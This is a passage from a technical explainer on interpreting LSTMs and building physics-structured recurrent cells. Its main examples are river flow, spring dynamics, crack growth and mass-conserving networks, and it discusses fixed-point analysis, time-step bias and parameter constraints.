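A second network sets the weights w and the constant b from the catchment's fixed attributes, such as its slope and vegetation. If a catchment has weights of 12 for snowmelt and 4 for rainfall-runoff and a constant of 0, the predicted flow for an event that is 75% snowmelt and 25% rainfall-runoff is 10.

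On later years, the copy's predictions matched the LSTM's with a median NSE of 0.70. The LSTM's own score of about 0.60 was measured against observed flow, so the copy's higher score does not show that it predicts floods better. Agreement with the LSTM fell to 0.25 when every catchment used the same six weights. Replacing the weighted sum with an ordinary neural network gave 0.60, so in this case the more readable final step also matched the LSTM more closely.

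But only that final step is readable. The network that produces the probabilities has about 18,700 parameters of its own and needs the LSTM's output to work. Since the probabilities add up to one, the prediction for a given catchment is an average of six fixed levels, weighted by the probabilities, and two floods with the same mix of concepts get the same predicted flow. For the model to distinguish a large snowmelt flood from a small one, the probabilities must change with the size of the flood as well as its cause, so a figure such as "75% snowmelt" does not describe cause alone.

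The concepts also depend on how the researchers summarised the SHAP values. When they used plain sums over three broad periods, the median agreement dropped to 0.24. Levinkopf and colleagues call the concept names "candidate" labels and warn that a systematic error in the LSTM could come with a plausible explanation.

### Testing single units with steps and waves

Probes and concepts describe an LSTM's state on a given day. A structured cell also specifies how the state changes from one day to the next, and recovering that information from an LSTM requires studying its dynamics.

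Engineers often examine an unknown device by feeding it a simple signal. If steady rain begins to fall on the draining store with k = 10 days, the outflow gets 90% of the way to its final level in 22 days. The time is the same whether 1 mm or 50 mm of rain falls each day, so this test can measure k without knowledge of the equation. If the rain rises and falls in a regular wave, the outflow follows at the same frequency, with a smaller swing and a delay.

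Hasani and colleagues ran both tests on isolated LSTM units. After a jump in the input, they recorded how long the unit's output took to settle and how far it moved. For a sine wave, they recorded the size and frequency of the response and whether it rose and fell with the input. In networks of 128 units, the average settling time was 7.0 steps for handwritten digits and 5.6 for stock prices. Settling times varied much more for digits, with a standard deviation of 4.1 steps compared with 1.7 for stock prices. In a 64-unit digit network, about 90% of the units responded at close to the input's frequency, as the draining store would, and almost half of the units moved in the opposite direction to the input.

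These measurements are easy to make and let a researcher sort units into fast and slow, but they are not values of k. An LSTM's gates respond to the input, so a unit may settle faster or slower after a large jump than after a small one, and each settling time applies only to the signal that produced it. Hasani and colleagues accept that simple signals cannot capture everything an LSTM does. The measurements are also harder to interpret for a river network because it has several inputs, and its response to a jump in rainfall may depend on the temperature at the time.

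### States that stop changing

Fixed-point analysis treats the layer as a whole. A fixed point is a state that the update rule leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. With 5 mm of rain a day, the draining store has a fixed point at 50 mm. Near a fixed point, a complicated network behaves almost like a linear one, which is much easier to understand.

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, introduced a simple way to find such points in a trained network. Write the update as h(t) = F(h(t−1), x), where h is everything the layer carries forward (for an LSTM, its cell state and its output). The speed of change at any state is measured by

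q(h) = |F(h, x) − h|²

up to a constant factor. An optimiser keeps the weights fixed and adjusts h to make q as small as possible. If q reaches zero, h is a fixed point, and if it becomes very small, h is a slow point, where the network lingers. The search starts many times from states that the network visits in normal use, because different starts lead to different points.

The next step is to calculate how a small disturbance around each point, h*, changes in one step:

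h(t) − h* ≈ J (h(t−1) − h*)

J is the table of derivatives linking today's state to yesterday's. Its eigenvalues, λ, are the factors by which independent patterns of disturbance grow or shrink at each step. A pattern with an eigenvalue between 0 and 1 fades with a time constant of τ = 1/|ln λ|. For the draining store, J is the single number 0.9, which gives τ = 9.5 days, close to k. (They differ because the store drains in daily steps.)

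Computing eigenvalues from the layer's derivatives avoids two of the problems with reading gates. The derivatives include the feedback through the layer's output, which the forget gate alone leaves out. Reordering the units or reversing their signs doesn't change the eigenvalues, so they can be compared between networks.

Sussillo and Barak tried the method on a network of 1,000 units that had to remember whether the latest pulse on each of three inputs was positive or negative, which gives eight possible combinations. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points, of which eight were stable, one for each combination. Most of the others were saddle points, which attract the state from every direction except one. When the researchers gradually strengthened a pulse, the network's state moved closer to a saddle point until it crossed over to the other memory. These results explain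 how the network works, but Sussillo and Barak chose simple tasks and left open whether the method would work on harder ones.

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) looked for fixed points in networks that judge whether a review is positive or negative. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, they found about 500 approximate fixed points, arranged along a line. A word such as "amazing" moved the state towards one end and "horrible" moved it towards the other, while neutral words had little effect. The slowest-decaying pattern in the state had a time constant of around 1,000 words, much longer than the average review of 175 words. The network therefore kept a running count of positive and negative words, and this count decayed little over the length of an average review. They found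 much the same arrangement in GRUs and two other designs, and on two other collections of reviews.

But a much simpler "bag of words" model, which ignores word order, also provides a running count. It scored 93.4% on the Yelp reviews, against 95.1% for the LSTM, and on IMDB film reviews it beat the LSTM, 88.5% to 86.9%. The analysis therefore explained the part of the LSTM that a word count could replace, but not what gave the LSTM its extra 1.7 points on Yelp. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that this had to do with phrases such as "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) followed this up with a GRU trained on artificial sentences, in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" reverses the next four. Besides the line of slow points, the paper identified faster-fading patterns linked to each of these words.

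The linear description also worked better as an explanation of the LSTM than as a replacement for it. Its error was about 10% for a single step, but the errors built up over a review, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original. A linear model trained directly on the reviews was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so training a simple model seems better than extracting one from an LSTM if the aim is to use it.

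Findings from one network may also not hold for another. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* (2025) reports that networks with different activation functions (the curve, such as tanh, that each unit applies to its input) solved the same tasks by different mechanisms and behaved differently on unfamiliar inputs.

For an LSTM that models a river, an analyst would have to hold the weather inputs constant, find where the state settles, and repeat this for other weather. Sussillo and Barak did the equivalent for a network that produced waves at 51 frequencies, each set by a constant input. They found a fixed point at the centre of each wave, and the eigenvalues there predicted the wave's frequency.

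### Networks small enough to draw

All these methods are easier to use on a smaller network. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, trained GRUs of one to four units to predict the choices of individual animals and people in six learning tasks. In one task, a monkey chose between two options, one rewarded 70% of the time and the other 30%, and these probabilities sometimes swapped without warning. The researchers compared the GRUs with more than 30 classical models of this kind of learning from psychology. On the animal data, a GRU with a given number of units predicted choices better than every classical model with the same number of states. The GRUs had more parameters (40 to 80 for one or two units, against 2 to 10 for the classical models), but the researchers scored all the models on trials held out from training.

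A one-unit GRU has a state of one number, so a plot can show everything it does. The researchers expressed the state as a preference, L = ln(P(A)/P(B)), where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of choosing each option. They then plotted the change in L after a trial against its current value, which gives a phase portrait. It has one curve for each of the four kinds of trial (A or B, rewarded or not), and a fixed point wherever a curve crosses zero. If a curve were a straight line sloping down through its fixed point, the preference would move a constant fraction of the way to that point on each trial, as the draining store does. For one monkey the curves were bent, so its learning rate depended on how strong its preference already was, an effect that none of the classical models included.

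With two units, the portrait becomes a map of arrows. In another analysis of a monkey's choices, this map showed that the value of an unrewarded option drifted towards the value of the other option, whereas standard models assume that it drifts towards zero. When the researchers added the new drift to a classical model, the model predicted the choices almost as well as the two-unit GRU did. This is perhaps the best argument for starting with a flexible network, because the analysis led to an equation people could write down and test.

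The conditions were favourable, though, because there were only four kinds of trial. A network modelling a river would need a different curve for every combination of rain and temperature. The GRUs also needed 500 to 3,000 trials from each subject before they outperformed the classical models. Training a large network on all the subjects and then training the small ones to copy it reduced this from 3,000 to 350 trials in one task. The best predictions of human choices needed 5 to 20 units, which was too many to draw, so Ji-An and colleagues summarised those networks by regression instead.

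LSTMs may also need only a few states to model rivers. Wang and Gupta (2026), in *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent*, trained very small LSTMs separately on each of 513 US catchments. They measured accuracy with the Kling–Gupta skill score, an alternative to the NSE on which 1 is also perfect. The median score was 0.81 with one unit and about 0.88 with two, and adding more units, up to five, hardly changed it. An LSTM with two units might be small enough to map, at least for fixed weather.

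Even so, its two states do not necessarily represent snow and soil water. Wang and Gupta compared two kinds of mass-conserving model, one with conventional hydrological pathways and one with freer connections between the states. The selected number of states was the same for both kinds in about 75% of catchments, but the detailed structure was the same in only 34%. Flow data seem to determine how many states a catchment model needs much better than they determine what those states represent.

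## Turning a known equation into a recurrent cell

Researchers try to work out what an LSTM's states represent after training, whereas the designer of a structured cell names the states beforehand, writes down how each one changes, and fits only the constants. The known equation still leaves several choices open, such as the length of the time step, and some of them change what a fitted constant means.

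### States and rates of change

The states must hold everything about the past that affects the future. The draining store needs one state, its content in millimetres. A weight on a spring needs two, position and velocity, because it can pass the same point moving up or down. For metal under repeated load, the state can be crack length.

No parameter value can fully make up for a state the designer leaves out. A river cell without a snow store predicts too much flow in winter and too little during the melt, year after year. An overall score can hide such errors, so Xia sorts them by season, air temperature, recent wetness and rainfall amount. Xia treats a bias as a fault in the structure only if it appears in both the training years and a separate development period, and reappears when training restarts from different random values.

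Each state then needs an equation for its rate of change. For the store, this is dS/dt = P − S/k, in millimetres per day. For the spring, the two equations are

dx/dt = v

dv/dt = (u − b v − c x)/a

where x is the position, v the velocity, u the applied force, a the mass, b the damping and c the stiffness.

When water flows between two stores in a cell, it must enter one at the same rate as it leaves the other. This keeps the total correct whatever formula sets the flow, but the formula can still be physically impossible. GR4J, a conventional river model, has a setting that brings in more water from outside the catchment as one of its stores fills. Xia removed this setting because the water would be flowing against the pressure difference and the feedback has no limit. In a simulation, a fault like this can show up as a store that keeps filling without enough rain to explain it.

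The designer also decides which constant to fit. Xia's groundwater store releases water at a rate of a_g W², where W is the amount of water it holds. The constant a_g is hard to compare between catchments because it depends on how much water passes through. Xia therefore fits τ, the average time that water spends in the store at the mean recharge rate ḡ, and computes a_g = 1/(ḡτ²). With a recharge of 1 mm a day and τ = 100 days, a_g is 0.0001 and the store settles at 100 mm. Fitting τ instead of a_g doesn't change the predictions, but it gives hydrologists a value in days that they can check for plausibility.

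### How the time step changes a parameter

A recurrent cell moves forward in steps, so the designer needs a rule for turning a rate into a change over one step. The simplest rule, explicit Euler, multiplies the rate at the start of the step by the step's length. The store's update rule, S(t+1) = S(t) + P(t) − S(t)/k, is an Euler step of one day.

A real store drains continuously, and its outflow slows during the day as the content falls. After a dry day it retains a fraction e^(−1/k) of its content, which is 0.513 for a true k of 1.5 days. The Euler cell retains 1 − 1/k, which equals 0.513 only if k is 2.055. Given perfect measurements of a dry spell, training would return a k of 2.055 days, and the predictions would still match the measurements exactly. Backward Euler, which uses the rate at the end of the step, would return a k that is too low.

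| Integration rule | Fraction retained per day | k that gives 0.513 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | e^(−1/k) | 1.5 days |
| Explicit Euler | 1 − 1/k | 2.055 days |
| Backward Euler | 1/(1 + 1/k) | 1.055 days |

The difference is always about half a time step. It matters little for a slow store, where a true k of 10 days becomes 10.5 or 9.5, but for the fast store the explicit Euler value of k is 37% too high. The cell's state also no longer equals the amount of water in the real store. In a steady rain of 5 mm a day, the real fast store holds 7.5 mm and the Euler cell holds 10.3 mm.

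Since the fit is perfect, the prediction error can't be used to detect that the fitted k depends on the step size. A better check is to retrain with a shorter step. In this example, the fitted k falls to 1.76 days with half-day steps and to 1.52 days with hourly steps.

Tests on simulated data can miss errors caused by a solver's time steps. *Torch-DPhys* (2026) describes a test on a simulated cooling loop with a pump and a heated core. A program fitted the pump's strength and the heating power to the flow and temperature at 12 moments over 500 seconds. It recovered both values exactly, but the data came from the same backward Euler solver used in the fit. The test confirms that the training method works, but it cannot show whether the solver's steps would distort values fitted to a real loop, because the simulated data contain the same distortion.

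One way to avoid the bias is to use the exact solution over a step, as Xia does wherever a formula exists. This matters most when the outflow rises steeply with the content. Xia's quick store, which handles water that reaches the river soon after rain, releases R⁵/(4X₃⁴) a day, where R is its content and X₃ a fitted size. If X₃ is 50 mm and the store holds 100 mm, a one-day Euler step would remove 400 mm, four times its content. The exact solution for the content after one day is R/(1 + (R/X₃)⁴)^(1/4), which leaves 49 mm and releases 51 mm.

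### When the steps are too long

With long enough steps, the Euler rule makes a stable system unstable. The limit for a spring is easy to derive. With no applied force, the motion is a combination of terms e^(λt), where λ solves aλ² + bλ + c = 0. If the spring is underdamped, meaning that it swings back and forth before it settles, the two solutions are complex numbers with real part −b/(2a) and squared magnitude c/a. One Euler step of length Δt multiplies each term by 1 + λΔt, so the swings die away only if

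|1 + λΔt|² = 1 − (b/a)Δt + (c/a)Δt² < 1

Subtracting 1 from both sides and dividing by Δt/a gives Δt < b/c, which does not depend on the mass. For b = 0.6 and c = 0.7, the limit is 0.857 seconds. With a mass of 0.5 and steps of 0.9 seconds, the computed swings grow by 2.7% per step, while the real spring's swings shrink. Over a thousand steps, the computed swings would grow by a factor of more than 10¹¹, and training would fail with enormous or undefined errors. Training also changes b and c, so a step length that is safe at the start may become unsafe later.

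Time steps well below the limit still bias the parameters. With the mass fixed at 0.5, a cell with steps of 0.1 seconds reproduces this spring's free swings only if b = 0.631 and c = 0.659.

The values b = 0.6 and c = 0.7 in the stability example come from Oddo's *PhyGRU*, whose cell combines the spring equation with a learned gate. Oddo used explicit Euler because it is simple and needs only one evaluation of the equation per step. The mean squared error on test data was 0.011 when the data were sampled every 0.01 seconds and the internal step was the same length. It was 1.69 with a step of 0.9 seconds, just over the stability limit, in both training and testing.

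That second run had a timing mismatch as well as instability. The data still arrived every 0.01 seconds, so the cell advanced its physics 90 times too far for each input. The same kind of mismatch explains why the error rose to 0.66 when Oddo trained a cell with steps of 0.01 seconds and tested it with steps of 0.005, even though shorter steps normally make integration more accurate. Each input moved the physics forward by only half the time that had passed. To use the 0.005-second step correctly, the cell must take two steps per measurement.

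An LSTM or GRU has a similar weakness, and it has no step length to adjust. *Learning the Constitutive Behavior of Materials via Neural Operators and Causal Attention* (2026) points out that sampling the same stretching of a material more finely changes such a network's series of hidden states, and therefore the stress it predicts. A structured cell with an exact update can switch from daily to hourly steps without retraining if its inputs are available hourly.

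### Keeping parameters in range

Training adjusts numbers without regard to what they stand for, so it may well make k negative. The usual remedy is to train a different number and compute the parameter from it. For example, if θ is trained and k = e^θ, then k is positive for every θ. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) describes such a substitution for electrical conductances, which must also be positive.

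To keep a parameter between two limits, the designer can write k = k_min + (k_max − k_min) σ(θ), where σ is the sigmoid that keeps an LSTM's gates between 0 and 1. A lower limit of one day makes sense for the daily Euler store, because a cell with a smaller k would release more water than it holds. *APIC* (Venkataramanan, 2026) uses a bounded sigmoid to predict four physical parameters on a logarithmic scale.

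Limits can also trap a parameter near the edge of its range, because the slope of σ falls from 0.25 in the middle of the range to about 0.01 at 99% of it. A value there moves about 25 times more slowly for the same error. If fitted values cluster at a limit, the limit may be wrong, or the parameter may be making up for a process that the cell lacks. Widening the range and retraining shows whether the values keep moving outwards, but telling the two explanations apart requires other evidence.

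### The starting state

The cell needs a starting value for the store's content, which usually hasn't been measured. In a draining store, the error from a wrong guess shrinks over time. If a store with k = 10 days really holds 50 mm and the cell starts empty, the error falls to 2 mm after 30 days. Modellers therefore run the cell through a spin-up period and ignore its errors during that time. The period must be long enough for the slowest store. With k = 300 days, 30% of the initial error remains after a year, and training may distort other parameters to compensate. A sign of this problem is that the cell's errors are large at the start of the record and slowly shrink. Alternatively, modellers can fit the starting content as another parameter.

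An error in a crack's starting length grows with time, because long cracks grow faster than short ones. With the metal and loads in the aircraft example below, a 5 mm crack under the heaviest load reaches 29 mm after five years, but a cell that starts at 5.5 mm predicts 51 mm. A spin-up period can't correct this error, so the starting length has to come from an inspection or from training.

### From states to measurements

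The output rule converts the states into the quantities the instruments record. A river gauge records flow in cubic metres per second, so the modeller multiplies the outflow in millimetres by the catchment's area. An outflow of one millimetre a day from 100 square kilometres is 1.16 cubic metres per second.

Some states never appear in the output. *RTS Smoother-Guided Learning of Physics-Based Neural Differential Models* (2026) uses an oscillator in which only the position is measured. These measurements still constrain the hidden velocity, because velocity is the rate of change of position.

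Adding a free scaling factor to the output of a physical cell is risky because it can hide a missing process. Suppose 40% of the rain evaporates but the store has no evaporation. A factor of 0.6 would correct the average flow, and the fit would look good, but the store would hold far too much water. Without the factor, the cell would predict too much flow every year, and the modeller would notice that something was missing.

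Timing errors do similar damage. The US river collection comes with a version of one weather dataset that records most of a day's rain on the following day, so Xia used a later version. With the original, a river could appear to rise before the rain that caused it, and training would shorten the cell's delays to compensate.

### Training through the steps

Suppose the store holds 100 mm, k is 10 days and there is no rain. The cell predicts an outflow of 10 mm, and the gauge records 12.5 mm. The squared error is 2.5² = 6.25. Its gradient, the rate at which it changes with k, follows from the chain rule:

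d(error)/dk = 2 (S/k − 12.5) × (−S/k²) = 2 × (−2.5) × (−1) = +5

A positive gradient means the error rises with k, so k should fall. With a learning rate of 0.2, the new value is 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 9 days. The exact answer is 100/12.5 = 8 days. Three more updates give 8.31, 8.04 and 8.00.

If the learning rate were 2, the first update would set k to 0, and the next prediction would divide by zero. If the program trained the logarithm of k instead, the gradient would be 10 × 5 = 50, and a learning rate of 0.002 would multiply k by e^(−0.1), giving 9.05 days. With this change, k could not become negative at any learning rate, though a very large rate could still give it a useless value.

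Real training uses many days, and k then affects the outflow in two ways. On the second dry day, the store holds 90 mm. A slightly larger k directly reduces that day's outflow by 0.9 mm for each day added to k, but it also leaves more water from the day before, which adds back 0.1 mm, so the net reduction is 0.8 mm. From the eleventh day on, the effect of the leftover water is larger than the direct reduction, and a larger k raises the outflow. The whole shape of the decline therefore helps to determine k.

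A program can compute these combined effects by backpropagation through time, also called unrolling, which stores the intermediate states. It can also use a continuous adjoint, which runs a second integration backwards in time, as *Time Without Timesteps* (2026) explains. The two results should agree, so comparing them can reveal programming errors. In the cooling-loop example, *Torch-DPhys* reports that unrolling and an adjoint method followed nearly identical paths and finished in seven or eight updates.

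### A cell for metal fatigue

Some published cells take the whole update from a known form, while others fix only part of it. The second group includes cells that combine an equation with learned gates, and the mass-conserving cells in *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall-Runoff Modeling* (2026). Those mass-conserving cells were slightly less accurate overall than an LSTM.

Nascimento and Viana (2019), in *Fleet Prognosis with Physics-informed Recurrent Neural Networks*, built a cell for damage that accumulates and never heals. Their example is a crack in an aircraft fuselage, which grows a little with every flight according to Paris's law:

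L(t) = L(t−1) + C ΔK(t)^m

ΔK(t) = F ΔS(t) √(π L(t−1))

The state L is the crack's length. ΔS is the range of stress during the flight, F depends on the geometry of the part, and ΔK measures how strongly the load acts on the crack tip. The constants C and m describe the metal, and engineers can find them in handbooks or by testing samples. In the paper's example, C is 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and m is 3.8, with stress in megapascals and length in metres. If F is 1, a flight with a stress range of 100 megapascals lengthens a 5 mm crack by 0.22 thousandths of a millimetre. At 130 megapascals, the crack grows 2.7 times as much.

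Nascimento and Viana used this fully physical cell to simulate 300 aircraft, each making four flights a day. They then replaced the formula for ΔK with a small neural network, keeping C and m fixed at their true values. They trained this version on the stress histories of 60 aircraft and a single measurement of each crack, taken at the end of the fifth year. The model overestimated crack length by up to 130% before training, but its predictions were within 15% of the true length across the whole fleet afterwards.

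The training error was calculated only at the last flight of the five years, because there were no earlier measurements to compare with, yet the cell reproduced the whole history of crack growth. Even five inspected aircraft were enough for fairly accurate predictions. These results show how a known law can help when measurements are rare. The main failure came when the 15 aircraft used for training had mostly short cracks, so the network had no examples of severe loading.

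The test was also easy because the cell contained the same law and constants that had produced the data. In real metal C and m vary, and Nascimento and Viana list this variation among the things still to include. The cell can also treat C, m and F as trainable, but crack lengths alone could not separate C from F. C and F enter the equation only as the product C F^m, so raising F by 20% has the same effect as doubling C. At least one of them must therefore be determined from other data.

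### An algorithm as a recurrent network

The known form can also be an algorithm instead of a law of physics. *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks Using Sequential Sparse Recovery* (Wisdom, Powers and colleagues, 2016) starts from an algorithm for reconstructing a signal from fewer measurements than the signal has values. Each column of a 128 × 128 greyscale image was one time step. The network received 32 numbers per column, each a known mixture of the column's 128 pixels, and had to recover the pixels.

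This is possible only with further assumptions. The algorithm assumes that a few standard patterns add up to each column, and that each column resembles a prediction from the previous one. It looks for the pattern weights h that minimise

½ |x − A D h|² + λ₁ |h|₁ + ½ λ₂ |D h − F D h_prev|²

Here x is the measurement, A describes how the measuring device mixes the pixels, D contains the patterns, and F predicts each column from the previous one. This F is different from the one used for cracks. The first term penalises disagreement with the measurement. The second penalises the use of many patterns, since |h|₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The third penalises departures from the prediction.

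The algorithm starts from the predicted column and repeats two operations. It adjusts h to reduce the first and third terms, using a step size of 1/α, and then moves every weight towards zero by λ₁/α, stopping at zero. If λ₁/α is 0.5, a weight of 2.0 becomes 1.5 and a weight of −0.3 becomes 0. Wisdom and colleagues wrote three rounds of this as three layers of a recurrent network and trained all the constants on 24,485 images.

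The network reconstructed test images more accurately than a three-layer LSTM and trained much faster. The structure improved accuracy, at least on this task, but the network also began training from a version of the algorithm that already worked, whereas the LSTM began from random weights. Wisdom and colleagues think this difference is why the network did better. They also note that the images may contain no long-range patterns for an LSTM to exploit.

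Training changed the constants in partly interpretable ways. The weight λ₁ rose from 0.5 to 3.07, which suggests that using few patterns mattered more than the starting values implied. But λ₂ fell from 1 to −0.04. It is defined as proportional to a variance times a precision, neither of which can be negative, so the trained value no longer has its intended meaning. Taken literally, a negative λ₂ slightly rewards a column for departing from the prediction. Wisdom and colleagues suggest constraining λ₂ to be nonnegative. That would make the value valid, but if λ₂ were held at zero, training would still have discarded the penalty. An LSTM's weights can take any value, so they give the reader no comparable warning.

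### Stability without named quantities

A designer can also borrow a property of physical systems without their equations. Fu, Saab and colleagues (2019), in *A Dynamically Controlled Recurrent Neural Network for Modeling Dynamical Systems*, added direct links from earlier states to an ordinary recurrent network:

h(t) = α₁ h(t−1) + … + α_n h(t−n) + φ(h(t−1), x(t))

The coefficients α are learned, and φ is a standard layer with a tanh. Fu and colleagues approximate the network by a linear one near its resting point, a method due to Lyapunov, and compute the eigenvalues. During training, they penalize the distance between these eigenvalues and chosen targets with magnitudes below 1. Keeping the magnitudes below 1 is also what makes the Euler spring stable, but the penalty encourages this without guaranteeing it.

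They tested the network on the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions are chaotic, so that tiny differences in the starting point soon lead to very different paths. The task was to predict the next point from the current one. The new network beat an LSTM in all 100 trials, and its errors were 80% lower on average. The LSTM did better on handwritten digits read row by row, classifying 98.5% correctly compared with 97.5% for the best version of the new network.

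Fu and colleagues conclude that LSTMs are ill-suited to systems governed by differential equations, because such systems depend only on their current state and need no memory. That holds for their test, where the input contained all three variables, but not for a river, where the inputs leave out stored snow and groundwater. The stability penalty was not the only reason for the result, since an ordinary recurrent network without it also beat the LSTM in all 100 trials. The coefficients α act on states that have no units, so the design adds control over the dynamics but no parameter that a scientist could check.

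### A river model with eleven parameters

Xia's river model, published in November 2026, began as a much smaller model, CaRT, which follows the procedure closely. It has a soil store, a quick store, a groundwater store and a snow store divided into five elevation bands.

| Parameter | What it denotes |
|---|---|
| C | how much water the soil can hold |
| K_p | how fast full soil drains to the groundwater |
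| X₃ | the size of the quick store |
| τ | average time in the groundwater store, in days |
| X₄ | the delay before direct runoff arrives |
| X₂ | losses across the catchment boundary |
| Five snow parameters | the temperature at which snow falls and melts, the melt per degree, the change of temperature with height, losses to the air and a correction to measured snowfall |

The fraction of the rain left after evaporation that runs off directly is set to the square of the soil's relative water content, so it is 25% when the soil is half full and 81% when it is 90% full. GR4J, from which CaRT is derived, also ties K_p to C by a fixed ratio, which makes C represent two things at once. Xia found no physical reason for this ratio and fitted K_p and C separately. Excluding the most extreme tenth of catchments at each end, the fitted K_p ranged from about a ninth of the GR4J value to seven times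 that value.

One of the eleven parameters, the snowfall correction, accounts for faulty measurements rather than a property of the catchment. It multiplies measured snowfall by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. This has little effect in most catchments, but in some US basins it changes total precipitation by up to about 30%, enough to hide other faults in the water balance.

Xia uses a neural network to compute each catchment's parameters once from fixed attributes such as soil and land cover. The network is trained on all the catchments together, instead of the parameters being fitted to each catchment separately. It is not used in the daily update, so a reader can still examine the eleven parameters it produces.

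CaRT reached a median NSE of 0.845 on British catchments and 0.723 on US ones, compared with 0.869 and 0.751 for an LSTM. To close the gap, Xia looked for systematic errors, proposed a process that could explain each one, and kept the process if it improved predictions in a development period. AI agents (Claude Code and Codex) did this work under Xia's direction, which cut the time between finding an error and testing a fix to a few hours. The final version, with 35 parameters and 14 states, scored 0.863 on British catchments and 0.765 on US ones.

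The added parts are less well founded than the original stores. Xia labels each one by its origin, and only some follow exactly from a stated assumption about small-scale processes. Others are "postulated" or "heuristic", meaning Xia chose their form by analogy with a known law or knew only their direction and limits. Three of the 14 states do not represent stored water: hillslope wetness, near-surface wetness and vegetation activity. The equation for hillslope wetness, for instance, is modelled on the one for the soil store. These states have sensible names and improve the predictions, but water balance alone is not enough to confirm that they are right.

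## Choosing how much of the dynamics to fix

A designer who trusts only part of an equation can fix that part and leave the rest to training. For a river, the safest part to fix is probably conservation of mass, because water that enters a catchment has to stay there or leave. Hydrologists are less sure how outflow depends on storage, and even less sure of the constants for a particular hillside.

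The table lists the main designs between a general LSTM and a fully specified cell. They can't be ranked exactly by how much of the dynamics they fix, since a known equation with a very flexible correction can leave more to be learned than a network constrained only to conserve mass.

| Design | What the designer fixes | What becomes readable | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-conserving LSTM | Rain equals outflow plus the change in storage | The amount of water in each cell | What each cell stands for, and the gate weights |
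| Mass-conserving perceptron | Conservation, the stores and the routes between them | Each store and the curve that sets its outflow | Whether a store matches its label |
| Known equation, parameters set by a network | The whole update rule | The states and the parameters | Why the network chose those parameters |
| Known equation plus a learned correction | Part of the update rule | The states and the known terms | The correction |
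| Piecewise-linear cell | Only the mathematical form | Fixed points and rates of decay | What the states stand for |

### Conservation only

Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021), in *MC-LSTM*, modified the LSTM so that its cell state holds a conserved quantity. They divide the inputs into two kinds. The mass input x(t) is the quantity to conserve, which for a river is the day's rain. The auxiliary inputs, such as temperature and the catchment's fixed attributes, only help to control the gates. The update is

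m(t) = R(t) c(t−1) + i(t) x(t)

c(t) = (1 − o(t)) ⊙ m(t)

h(t) = o(t) ⊙ m(t)

The input gate i(t) divides the rain among the cells. Its entries must add up to 1, so the network computes a sigmoid for each cell and divides each one by their sum. Sigmoids of 0.56 and 0.24, for example, become shares of 0.7 and 0.3. The redistribution matrix R(t) moves water between cells. Each of its columns adds up to 1, so everything a cell held yesterday ends up in some cell today. The output gate o(t) sets the fraction that each cell releases and, unlike in an ordinary LSTM, the cell's storage falls by that same fraction.

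Suppose two cells hold 60 and 40 mm, no water moves between them, and 10 mm of rain falls. If the cells receive shares of 0.7 and 0.3 of the rain, they then hold 67 and 43 mm. If they release fractions of 0.1 and 0.5, they lose 6.7 and 21.5 mm (28.2 mm in total) and keep 60.3 and 21.5 mm (81.8 mm in total). The released and stored water add up to 110 mm, the same amount the cells held before the release. If R(t) instead moved a fifth of the first cell's water into the second before the rain fell, both cells would hold 55 mm after the rain. They would then release 33 mm and keep 77 mm, which also adds up to 110 mm.

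Hoedt and colleagues prove that this balance holds over any number of steps. The proof depends only on how the network normalises its gates, so even an untrained network conserves water exactly, however inaccurate its predictions are.

A mass-conserving network that predicts river flow must account for the rain that never reaches the gauge, most of which evaporates. Hoedt and colleagues therefore exclude one cell's outflow from the prediction and call that cell the trash cell. If the first cell in the example were the trash cell, the predicted flow would be 21.5 mm and the other 6.7 mm would count as lost. This change improved accuracy, but no measurement of evaporation constrains the amount lost. According to *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (2026), which introduces a related design called PECAN, hydrologists have interpreted the trash cell as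 a mixture of unresolved losses, including evaporation.

### What conservation makes readable

The cells of this network hold millimetres of water, unlike those of an ordinary LSTM. In one US basin, the sum of four cells had a correlation above 0.8 with the snowpack simulated by a standard snow model, although the network had never received snow data. Because this is a plain sum and not a weighted probe, the result is itself an amount of snow. Conservation also removes one of the LSTM's symmetries, the freedom to reverse a cell's sign, because a store cannot hold a negative amount of water.

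The cells still have no labels, so somebody has to find the four that follow the snow. A cell may also hold a quantity that nobody would think to look for. In one of the paper's arithmetic tests, the network had to add up x₆ + x₇ and x₇ + x₈ over a sequence and then add the two totals. Because x₇ belongs to both totals and a conserving network cannot count it twice, the network could not use one cell for each total, as a person probably would. Instead, it learned to put half of x₆, all of x₇ and half of x₈ into one cell, send everything else to the other, and double the first cell's content at the end. This gave the correct answer, but neither cell held either total.

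The gate weights are as hard to interpret as an LSTM's, and there are more of them. The river network has 64 cells and 31 auxiliary inputs, and each of the 4,096 entries of R(t) depends on all the auxiliary inputs, the rain and the content of every cell. The published equations imply about 410,000 parameters, compared with about 25,000 for an LSTM layer with the same inputs and number of cells.

Some physical knowledge did shape the choice of formulas. For the redistribution matrix, Hoedt and colleagues got the best results from a function that can return exactly zero. They suspect that this helped because water never moves directly between some stores, for instance from groundwater to snow. A softmax, the more common way to make numbers add up to 1, always moves at least a little water between every pair of cells. The function they chose allows zeros, but the model learns where to put them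 during training.

On 447 US basins, the constrained model was slightly less accurate than the ordinary LSTM by median NSE (0.744 against 0.763), but its bias on the highest flows was slightly smaller.

The states of a mass-conserving network represent physical amounts only if its mass input does. *Fast-Slow Streamflow Model Using Mass-Conserving LSTM* (Paredes Quiñones, Zortea and Martins, 2021) replaced the rain input with the output of a small neural network that takes rain and soil moisture. On 32 gauges in southern Brazil, the average NSE was 0.70, against 0.66 for an ordinary LSTM. The cells conserve the small network's output, but that output is no longer measured water, so a state of 50 doesn't mean 50 mm. For comparison, the paper also tested the original design with soil moisture as a mass input. This is questionable because soil moisture is water already in the ground, so adding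 it every day counts the same water repeatedly.

### Letting unexplained water in and out

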